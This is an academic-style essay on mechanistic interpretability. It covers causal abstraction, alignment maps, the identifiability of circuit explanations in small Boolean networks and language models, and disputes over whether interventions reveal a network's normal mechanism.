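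Even a rotation has many adjustable quantities. A hidden state of *d* numbers gives it *d*(*d* − 1)/2 of them, or 523,776 when *d* is 1,024. But this total stays the same however many prompts we test, whereas the map in the proof needs a separate decision for every pair of prompts. The general result therefore doesn't carry over to linear maps. Still, not every linear match is trustworthy, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues later found that linear maps can also produce matches from directions that are causally unrelated in the network's normal operation.

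Allowing only linear maps could also hide real variables. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols can encode a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. A linear map cannot separate position from identity in these "onion" representations. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, though some models use several dimensions for a single concept.

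Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss what a network is doing, but if we allow any map, a match gives us no information about the network. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in the map for a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Recent work still uses linear maps. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, describes non-linear schemes but uses distributed alignment search to look for variables in a small linear subspace.

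### Maps trained on a small network

To see whether more complex maps cause trouble in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is four vectors of four numbers each. The answer is "true" if the first two vectors are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each until it was right more than 99% of the time, then tested three algorithms on it.

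- One works out separately whether each pair is equal, then compares the results.
- Another works out whether the first pair is equal, and does everything else in a single step.
- The third copies the first vector into a variable and computes the answer from that variable and the other three vectors.

The experiments compared the identity map, which leaves the neurons as they are, with linear maps (rotations, possibly with a reflection) and non-linear maps. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which become more flexible with more or wider layers.

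Where a variable seems to be in the network depends partly on which maps we try. The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the two algorithms that compare pairs had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, as previous work had found. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the network has combined the variables by that point. With non-linear maps, the drop vanished and IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

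Sutter and colleagues also tested networks with random weights. The most complex maps still achieved an IIA above 80% for the algorithm that checks both pairs. These networks had not learned a method for solving the task, so the maps cannot have revealed one. Simpler maps reached high scores only gradually as the network trained.

The algorithm that copies the first vector, however, stayed at around 50% IIA with all three kinds of map, about what guessing would achieve. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same hidden state in samples of 1,280,000, which suggests that the network had not lost the information about the first vector. But some hidden states were extremely close together. In the first layer, the smallest distance between the hidden states of inputs that agreed on both equality variables was about a twentieth of the smallest distance for inputs that did not. To match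 this algorithm, a map has to magnify tiny differences that hardly affect what the network does.

The non-linear map could do this only for a small set of examples. With 1,000 training examples, its IIA on the training data was above 99%, but with 1,280,000 it did not exceed 55%. Sutter and colleagues think the map lacked the capacity. Geiger and colleagues cite the paper as showing that suitable interventions are strikingly hard to learn. That is true of this algorithm, but the non-linear maps could be matched to the other two with little difficulty.

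Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known in advance. The task was to compute (P and Q) or (Q and R), where each of P, Q and R is true when two particular vectors are equal. One algorithm for this task computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" as separate variables, while another uses the variables "Q" and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to encode the first algorithm's variables in particular neurons of its second layer, and another network to do the same for the second algorithm.

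With linear maps, the built-in algorithm seemed to match each network perfectly, while the other algorithm scored only about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the second. So the flexible non-linear maps largely removed a real distinction that the researchers had built into the networks.

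### Language models that cannot do the task

The tests on language models used indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm then picks the other name.

Sutter and colleagues used four models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps achieved perfect IIA on all four when the models' weights were still random. After full training, IIA was lower for the two smaller models, although the maps could still align the algorithm with them.

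Such a match is possible because even a random network turns different sentences into different hidden states. A flexible map can then learn the task that the network hasn't learned, by recovering the names and their order from those states and outputting a new state that leads to the required name.

The map did not have to be as complex once the model had learned the task. The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout training, but maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. The linear map came close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. However, its score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may supply some of the ability itself.

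The perfect scores on random networks also depended on names that the test sentences could share with the otherwise different training sentences. When the test used entirely new names, no map worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well.

These experiments do not straightforwardly confirm the theorem. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover random networks or small Pythia models. It also assumes countable inputs, but the hierarchical equality task uses vectors of real numbers. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a map exists, not that the map can be learned. In one of five further training runs of the largest model, the network learned the task, but even complex maps failed to match it to the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues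 attribute this mainly to poor training of the map.

In another respect, the trained maps did better than the theorem guarantees. The map in the proof amounts to extreme overfitting, but the trained maps often worked on sentences that were not in their training data, at least when the names in those sentences were. The experiments are therefore separate evidence that flexible maps are a problem in practice.

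### Rocks, walls and automata

Philosophers had a similar dispute about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. *Computation in Context* (2024) describes a simple view on which an object implements a computation if we can map its physical states to computational states so that its changes mirror the computation's steps. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that this view makes implementation trivial. Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock goes through the physical states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ over four minutes. If we define A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. With suitable definitions, the rock implements any other machine of this simple kind too.

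John Searle made a similar claim in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. He suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

David Chalmers replied in *On implementing a computation* (1994) that the causal structure of an object has to mirror the formal structure of the computation. Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. A real implementation also has to make the right transitions from states it could have been in but wasn't. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers found that this requirement doesn't rule out trivial implementations of the simplest machines. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it still implements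 all of them, because we can match each machine's states to readings of the clock and dial. He therefore turned to machines whose states have several components, and required each component to correspond to a separate part of the object.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop objects to appealing to transitions that never occur. He is arguing against the idea that running the right program could produce conscious experience. His objection has less force for interpretability, because researchers can intervene on a network and see what happens.

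As Geiger and colleagues say, the theorem is a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because the algorithm it matches can have many separate variables and the match covers interventions as well as ordinary runs. It avoids Chalmers's reply because the separate parts are latent variables, which the map defines. In the proof, each of these variables identifies the input, so they work rather like Chalmers's dial. The proof would fail if the parts had to be neurons. That rule would restore the force of Chalmers's requirement, but it would exclude any variable that a network spreads over neurons with other functions.

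### A genuine implementation that explains little

Geiger and colleagues reject the objection that a match through such a contrived map is not an implementation at all. They are interventionists about causal explanation, and by that standard the match is flawless because it correctly predicts what would happen under every intervention on the algorithm and lets us change one variable while leaving the others alone. They even suggest reading the proof as a recipe for controlling a network, at least in principle, in terms of whatever algorithm we like.

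They illustrate the problem with a circuit for hierarchical equality. The circuit computes whether the first pair is equal, but it computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, without separately computing whether the second pair is equal. We can still recover that variable, because the second pair is equal exactly when the final answer agrees with the result for the first pair. Under a suitable translation, the circuit therefore implements the algorithm that checks both pairs. But the corresponding interventions are awkward. To set "the first pair is equal" to true, we have to fix one component and rewire another so that it depends only on the second pair.

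Many people would deny that this circuit really uses the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about good explanation, not implementation. They find it hard to see what a contrived map would lack if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one moment. But we usually also want to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived map helps little with that. They conclude that a network can implement a computation that explains very little, and that which maps are suitable may depend on the system, the task and our explanatory aims.

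This is a sensible way to stop the theorem from making every algorithm a good explanation, but they concede too much about explaining a single behaviour. Suppose we only want to know why a model wrote "are" after "The keys next to the counter". Under the map for ODD, the latent variable that shows whether the number of letters is odd also identifies the entire prompt, including whether the subject is plural. Matching the algorithm therefore gives us no reason to think that the letter count contributed to the verb when nobody intervened. We can reasonably ask for causal faithfulness even if we don't want to predict anything else.

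### A free map and a free relevance relation

Kitcher and Salmon made Aristotle's origins relevant to a porch light by putting the right pair into a set. The theorem's proof uses much the same method. For each mixed list of latent variables, it uses a hidden state chosen to give the output the algorithm requires. In both constructions, one first decides what should explain what, and then defines a relation or a map to fit.

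However, the theorem has a stricter factual requirement than Kitcher and Salmon's argument, which needs only two true propositions. The algorithm must agree with the network on every input. This rules out the simplest version of the letter-count explanation, because it makes wrong predictions even without an intervention, and no alignment map can correct those. The requirement doesn't rule out irrelevant variables added to a correct procedure. ODD passes because the algorithm computes the right verb in the usual way and adds a pointless check.

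A match also gives us a kind of control over the network that Aristotle's origins do not give us over the porch light. If we use the map to replace ODD's value with its value from a prompt with an even number of letters, the network writes "is" instead of "are". But this control has little to do with letters. The third assumption already guarantees a hidden state that produces "is", and we could insert that state without mentioning any algorithm. ODD only determines when the map inserts it. The experiment therefore just confirms that the later layers respond to the hidden state we give them.

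Interpretability researchers therefore face a version of the dilemma that Kitcher and Salmon posed for van Fraassen. They can leave the alignment map unrestricted and make matches trivial, or restrict it and explain why the restriction is right. The second option looks more promising here than it did for van Fraassen, because a restriction on the map can be a hypothesis about how networks encode information, which evidence can support or undermine.

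The evidence so far is suggestive but limited. Linear maps identified the built-in algorithm in the experiment with P, Q and R, but the researchers had trained those networks to keep the variables in particular neurons, which suits a linear map. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps followed the model's own ability more closely than non-linear maps did. Sutter and colleagues think this might favour the linear representation hypothesis, but say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. They also note that testing ideas about how networks encode information may be circular if the method already assumes one of them.

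Even so, a researcher who chooses a class of maps beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the algorithm they favour, gives up the freedom that the proof depends on. They can no longer make the letter count control the verb by mapping each mixed state wherever is convenient. But if they are wrong about how the network encodes information, the test may reject a true account.

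## When several conflicting accounts pass the same test

Even if an audience agrees on the question, chooses a class of alignment maps before seeing any results, and fixes a passing score, several accounts of a network may still pass. A set of criteria makes explanations identifiable if only one explanation satisfies it. The term comes from statistics, where a model's parameters are identifiable if the available observations could determine them uniquely.

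*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out what the audience has to fix. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish, much as interpretability methods can find explanations in networks with random weights. The paper describes an explanatory task by three choices: a distribution μ over questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how far an explanation's answer is from the truth. The error of an explanation *e* is then

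L(*e*) = the average of D(*q*(N), *e*(*q*)) over questions *q* drawn from μ

where *q*(N) is the network's own answer to the question and *e*(*q*) is the answer that *e* gives. If the questions are interchange interventions and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 − L(*e*).

Once the audience has made all three choices, each explanation's error is a matter of fact, and so is the list of explanations with the lowest error. But the list may have several entries, and the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Asking fewer questions won't shorten the list, because explanations that answer every question correctly will still do so after the audience drops some questions.

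### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicting explanations that pass the same test. They trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and kept the networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output has 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to keep some connections and delete the rest. With four neurons in each hidden layer, there are about 268 million.

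An explanation in their sense has two parts, an algorithm and a location in the network. Researchers can look for these in either order.

- They can start with the location, by finding a circuit, which is a subset of the neurons and connections that reproduces the network's behaviour without the rest. They then interpret the circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. The tests are whether the circuit gives the right outputs and whether the gates consistently fit the neurons' values.
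- They can start with the algorithm and search for parts of the network that match its variables. The test is IIA.

At every stage, several candidates passed the same test. In one XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly, and each had on average about 536 interpretations that fitted its neurons. When the search started with the algorithm instead, several algorithms matched the same network, and a single algorithm could match it in several places.

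Méloux and colleagues found that the ties persisted when they enlarged the networks, trained them for longer or shorter periods, added noise, or trained one network on several tasks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up that also used small networks and Boolean tasks, found that wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that push a network towards using fewer connections were only weakly associated with having a single circuit.

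Finding 85 perfect circuits does not mean that almost anything can explain almost anything, as Kitcher and Salmon concluded. A circuit that gets even one of the four XOR inputs wrong has failed, regardless of what anyone hoped to find. The 85 circuits are still a problem for someone who expected a network to have one correct mechanistic account, though how serious a problem depends on whether the accounts really conflict.

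### Two ways to compute XOR

Méloux and colleagues describe the explanations they found as incompatible. They ask separately whether the location and the algorithm are unique, so a difference in either counts against identifiability. That is a reasonable way to test for uniqueness, but two explanations can differ in location or algorithm without contradicting each other, as a small hand-built example shows.

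Méloux and colleagues consider an algorithm for XOR that computes NOT-BOTH and AT-LEAST-ONE and outputs "true" if both are true. Another algorithm computes ONLY-A and ONLY-B and outputs "true" if either is true. The table gives the intermediate variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

| A | B | NOT-BOTH | AT-LEAST-ONE | ONLY-A | ONLY-B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
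| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now take a network with two hidden neurons. Neuron *p* is on unless both inputs are on, neuron *q* is on when at least one input is on, and the output is on when *p* and *q* both are. This hidden layer does not compute ONLY-A, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each turn on both neurons, and no alignment map can recover which input was on. (The theorem that any algorithm can be matched to any network doesn't apply here, because it assumes that different inputs produce different hidden states.) The two algorithms therefore conflict as accounts of this layer, and only one is correct.

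### Rivals that do not contradict each other

Suppose we add two more hidden neurons. Neuron *r* is on when only A is on, and neuron *s* is on when only B is on. The output now turns on if *p* and *q* are both on, or if either *r* or *s* is on. A researcher who switches off *r* and *s* finds that the circuit through *p* and *q* computes XOR with zero error. Another researcher switches off *p* and *q* and finds the same for the circuit through *r* and *s*.

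Both researchers are right if they claim only that their circuit is sufficient. If each also claims that the network computes XOR through that circuit alone, the claims contradict each other, and both are false. An interchange intervention shows this for the algorithm with NOT-BOTH. With (1, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying only *p* switches it off, so the algorithm predicts "false". The network still outputs "true" because *r* is on. A similar intervention on *r* refutes the claim that the network relies only on ONLY-A and ONLY-B.

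*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, where several causes are each enough to produce the outcome, like the two sparks that could each start a fire. It argues that causal tests are especially prone to this problem, and that the main remedy is a richer set of interventions. With probes, which predict a concept from hidden states without intervening, the more common problem is that many different models fit the same data, and the main remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed.

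Other rivals differ only in their labels. The neuron *p* is on when NOT-BOTH is true, but we could equally say that it is off when BOTH is true. Likewise, *q* is off when NEITHER is true. The original network then outputs "true" when BOTH and NEITHER are both false. This looks like another algorithm, with other variables and another final gate:

- (not (A and B)) and (A or B)
- not ((A and B) or (not (A or B)))

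But copying the value of *p* from another input copies NOT-BOTH and BOTH at the same time, so the two accounts make the same prediction for every interchange intervention. Méloux and colleagues' XOR examples include two formulas related in this way and matched to the same neurons. Counting each choice of labels separately can quickly inflate the number of interpretations, since one interpretation of a circuit with five hidden neurons has 2⁵, or 32, versions.

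Some interpretations differ only about states that never occur in normal operation. In the two-neuron network, *p* and *q* are never both off, so we could describe the output neuron as an AND gate or as a gate that comes on when *p* and *q* have the same value. The two gates agree on all four inputs and differ only when *p* and *q* are both off. Two of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues list for an XOR circuit differ in much the same way. This disagreement is factual, because we can create the missing state. Copying *q* from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 1) turns both neurons off. The network then outputs "false", as an AND gate would, while the other gate would output "true". Values recorded in normal operation could not have distinguished the two gates.

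Two accounts may also describe a network at different levels of detail. "The network computes XOR" and "the network computes NOT-BOTH and AT-LEAST-ONE, then combines them" are compatible, because the second only adds the intermediate steps. Two circuits can also differ only because one includes a connection that does nothing. This may be common in easy tasks. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that as tasks became simpler, networks collapsed to one causal pathway with a growing number of redundant circuits.

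The figures of 85 circuits and 536 interpretations each therefore show that the criteria do not select a unique explanation, but they do not show how many of the remaining explanations contradict one another. To count those, we need a way to tell when two explanations are equivalent.

### When two interpretations are the same

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a formal criterion for when two interpretations are equivalent. They call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation is a causal abstraction of the network under some permitted alignment map. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, so we can interpret a network in one way whenever we can interpret it in the other.

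For approximate cases, the paper measures how far apart two interpretations are by the distance between their sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any implementation of one interpretation to the closest implementation of the other, taken in both directions.

This criterion gives sensible results for the XOR examples. If the permitted maps let us swap "true" and "false", every implementation of one relabelled algorithm also implements the other, so the two are equivalent. The NOT-BOTH and ONLY-A algorithms are not equivalent if we require their variables to appear in the hidden layer, because the two-neuron network implements only the NOT-BOTH algorithm.

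But we have to fix the permitted maps and the level of detail first. Sun and Toneva prove that without a fixed level, any two networks with the same outputs count as having equivalent interpretations. In the proof, they describe each network as a single step from input to output, and at that level any networks with the same outputs have the same algorithm. They also note that for any two circuits with the same outputs, one could build a network that runs both in parallel and averages the results. Both circuits are then abstractions of that network, although the proof covers only interventions on its inputs and outputs.

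Whether two algorithms count as the same therefore depends on the level an audience chooses, which is a concession to pragmatic theories. But once the audience has chosen a level, it does not determine which networks implement an interpretation.

Nobody can list every implementation of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva also developed an approximate test that compares networks without identifying their algorithms. They copy a network and change only parts that don't affect the task, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then use linear maps to check whether the original's hidden states are more similar to the copy's than to another network's. If the other network uses the same algorithm as the original, the copy should be closer only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is 1 if the copy is closer half the time and 0 if it is always closer.

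They tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between that group and the other two.

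Sun and Toneva also tested language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found that the families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

These results are good evidence that networks with nearly identical outputs can differ in how they compute them, and that researchers can detect the difference. But they don't show which algorithm a network uses. The measure of resemblance also depends on the assumption that a linear map captures what matters in the hidden states.

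### An undetected fact or no further fact

When two conflicting accounts pass the same tests, there may be a fact about which is correct that the tests don't detect, or there may be no such fact. The tie alone doesn't show which is the case.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although only one is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart without a magnet. Similarly, if the tone of the texts in an experiment changes whenever the topic does, researchers cannot tell from the data whether a network represents tone and topic separately. Joshi and colleagues conclude that researchers can identify explanations only up to an equivalence class, a set of explanations that they cannot tell apart using the available interactions with the network.

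Research on modular addition offers a real example of a better test. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2. A summary from IAIFI, an American research institute for AI and physics, describes a known algorithm called the Clock, which treats each number as an angle on a circle, combines the angles by multiplication, and reads off the answer. A network with ordinary attention, the mechanism that lets transformers combine information from different positions, used this algorithm. Researchers found that another network, which lacked trainable attention, gave the same sums using a different algorithm, which they named the Pizza. Its answers alone might have suggested the Clock, but its output scores responded to the two numbers in a perfectly symmetrical way that did not fit the Clock. There was already a fact about which algorithm the network used, even though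 its answers had not revealed it.

In other cases the question is incomplete. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined three published circuits and found that their scores depended heavily on how the researchers disabled the rest of the model. Two of the circuits, including one for indirect object identification, scored much worse under a more precise method. The paper concludes that a set of prompts does not by itself define a correct circuit.

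Suppose a researcher wants to find the circuit that makes a model predict "are" after "The keys next to the counter". She could replace every value outside the proposed circuit with its average over many prompts of the same form. These averages preserve whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit only has to explain why the model chooses "are" rather than "is". If she sets the outside values to zero instead, the circuit may also have to explain why the model produces a verb at all. Both methods can give correct results, but about different contrast classes. The question of which circuit is correct is incomplete without a contrast, as is the question of why Adam ate the apple.

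Ties between relabelled accounts are also harmless, because there is nothing left to discover that would separate them. Two such accounts give the same value for every neuron and the same result for every intervention. They differ only in whether a value is labelled "NOT-BOTH is true" or "BOTH is false", so a better instrument wouldn't help to choose between them.

If accounts that pass the same test predict different results for some other possible experiment, the disagreement is about an undetected fact, even if nobody can yet run that experiment. In large networks, there are far too many possible interventions to try them all, and it may be hard to tell in advance which ones would distinguish between the accounts.

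### Whether prediction and control are enough

A pragmatist can respond to these ties by dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. If two accounts both predict what a network will do and help people control it, we can use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues allow that an explanation may not need to be unique for prediction and control. They think ties become a problem if researchers expect an explanation to provide understanding, but they also point out that several valid theories coexist in some sciences.

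This response is more demanding than it sounds, because accounts that tie on one test can differ in how useful they are. An engineer who wants to stop the four-neuron network from computing XOR might have a circuit through *p* and *q* that scores perfectly. If she switches *p* off, the network still computes XOR through *r* and *s*. The perfect score does not guarantee control, and she needs to know about the other route even if she has no interest in finding the one true algorithm. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about proxies, the measurable targets that pragmatic researchers use to judge their methods. Switching off a circuit may suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but fail on new ones. In their view, success on a proxy needs to be backed by an argument about when it should carry over.

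So a pragmatist has to treat many disagreements as factual, including whether a circuit gives the right outputs, whether another route can replace it, and whether a gate would respond as predicted in a state that someone might create. She can ignore a difference that would not affect any prediction or intervention within the range she cares about. If she never expects *p* and *q* to be off together, she need not decide between the AND gate and its rival. Another pragmatist whose plans include that case would have to decide, and the network's output in that case would determine the right answer for both of them.

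Someone who demands a unique explanation will not let the range of interests decide which disagreements matter. On a realist view, a network implements a particular algorithm, so if conflicting accounts pass the same test, the evidence is incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that realists need identifiability more than anyone, because without it they have no grounds for claiming to have found that algorithm. This reply is fair, and it applies even if realists are right that the network implements a particular algorithm.

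But sometimes nothing in a network makes one account correct and its rivals wrong. Suppose two neurons are exact duplicates, with the same inputs and the same effect on the output, and either alone would be enough to produce the behavior being explained. Then there is no fact about which one is really responsible. The complete description is that either is sufficient, and a realist can accept this without giving up realism. Preferring the simpler account would not help, since an account that names one neuron is as simple as an account that names the other. Anyone who reasonably requires a unique account therefore has to count relabelled accounts as the same account and accept redundancy as a feature of the network.

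Disagreements are harder to resolve when two accounts tie because each uses its own flexible alignment map, as the accounts with NUMBER and ODD can. A pragmatist who only wants to switch the verb could use either. But whether the letter count influences the verb in normal operation is still a factual question, and we can't settle it from two perfect scores.

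## Interventions that succeed without describing the computation

Researchers swap part of a hidden state to change the network's output and to find the part that the output normally depends on. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can change the output but mislead us about which part the output normally depends on, even when the alignment map is linear and the swap changes the hidden state along only one direction.

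### A dormant route to the right answer

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. Given a number x, it computes three hidden values, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x.

- h₁ is disconnected. It carries the input, but the output ignores it.
- h₂ is dormant. It would affect the output, but it is 0 for every input.
- h₃ carries the input and passes it on to the output.

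Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Copying only h₁ or only h₂ leaves the output at 1. But if we swap along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, the base takes the source's value for h₁ + h₂, which is 5, and keeps its own value for h₁ − h₂, which is 1. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

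So this swap has the same effect as copying h₃, although it leaves h₃ unchanged. It takes the information about the source from h₁ and changes the output through h₂. In normal operation, h₁ doesn't affect h₂ or the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. The task was again indirect object identification, in which a sentence names two people and the model has to predict the name of the one who receives something. Earlier work had found that the model relies on which name came first, and that attention supplies this information. Makelov and colleagues instead looked for the information in another component of layer 8, a block that expands the hidden state to 3,072 values and then compresses it to 768. The compression discards at least three quarters of the 3,072 dimensions, so many directions in the block are disconnected from its output.

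A swap's score is the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that it removes. At 100% the model has no preference left on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name. Distributed alignment search found a direction in the block, and swapping along it removed 46.7% of the preference. Without the part of this direction that the compression discards, the swap removed 13.5%. Swapping all 3,072 values at once slightly strengthened the preference for the right name.

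The results were very different for a direction in layer 8's output hidden state. Swapping the value along this direction removed 140.7% of the preference, or 127.5% without the part of the direction that has no effect on the relevant attention heads. Swapping the entire hidden state removed 123.6%.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think it is normal for a genuine representation to overlap with directions that later steps ignore. The inputs determine how hidden states vary, and hidden states need not vary only in ways that later steps use.

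To show this, they apply the test to h₃. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. By their calculation, swapping only the part that affects the output moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the full effect. The test would therefore reject the one direction that both sides accept as genuine.

That figure depends on leaving the effective part shorter than length 1. Swapping along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Rescaling the effective part to that length makes the hidden state (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so h₃ keeps its full effect. The combined direction of h₁ and h₂ also keeps its full effect, because its effective part points the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate the two directions in this network, though not for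 the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this example are artificial, since rotating the hidden values can make the combined direction play the role of h₃.

The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 results. Swapping along the direction in the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Since the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right, Wu and colleagues think the method failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had preferred to measure how much the model's preference shifted, because several components can contribute to one signal, and three effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that this measure can reach about 50% when the probability of the right name has fallen only from 0.505 to 0.5025.

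Another experiment made a larger model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so a match supports only the uninteresting algorithm that returns the source's answer. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the GPT-2 experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

I think the overlap with ignored directions is weak evidence against an explanation, and the swap of the whole block is much stronger evidence. If later layers normally got the order of the names from this block, importing all its values from the other sentence should have weakened the preference for the right name, but it did not. Makelov and colleagues consider the possibility that the block sends two signals that normally cancel, and that swapping one direction separates them. They find this unlikely, partly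 because they found an effective direction even after replacing the block's weights with random ones. They are probably right, but they need this argument because the successful swap of one direction is compatible with both views.

### Departures from normal hidden states

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether interventions put networks into states they would not otherwise reach. Suppose the normal hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in the disc, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it. This can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produce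 such states in real models.

Many departures from a network's normal hidden states are harmless. If later layers use only the sign of some value, changing it from 2 to 5 does not affect the output, even if 5 never normally occurs with the rest of that hidden state. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in normal operation but affects the output under intervention.

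One of their examples has three units, u₁, u₂ and u₃. The network answers A if any unit is on and B if none is. Inputs of class A turn on u₁ or u₂, and no input turns on u₃. A common intervention adds the average difference between A states and B states to a B state, which should change the answer to A. The example has two B states, and the intervention works on both. One changes to A because u₁ comes on, as it might for a real A input. The other changes only because u₃ comes on.

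Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. An engineer who says only that this intervention produces the answer A is right about both states, but a researcher who says that it works through the network's normal route to A is wrong about the state that relies on u₃. The engineer may also have a problem later, because when Grant and colleagues added a value representing context to the network, the altered state gave A in some contexts but an unrelated answer, C, in others, including contexts where the network would not normally answer C.

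They had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to develop one by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions depended on them.

Measuring how far an intervention moves the hidden state did not reliably identify successes that relied on a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest normal state did worse than chance, because those successes tended to be closer to normal states than genuine ones were. Distributed alignment search also found the planted pathways readily. For the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task relied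 mainly on the planted pathway.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test that keeps neurons later in the network within the ranges they have in normal runs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. In models without planted pathways, the test flagged at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions. This low rate is only partly reassuring, because the test also missed nearly all the successes that depended on one kind of planted pathway. It flagged at most 2.6% of them when the pathway kept each neuron within its normal range and only the combination of values was abnormal.

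### A gender that seems to control number

Interventions can also mislead us by connecting two directions that the network uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They add a neuron to one layer, with the value −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. It continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is".

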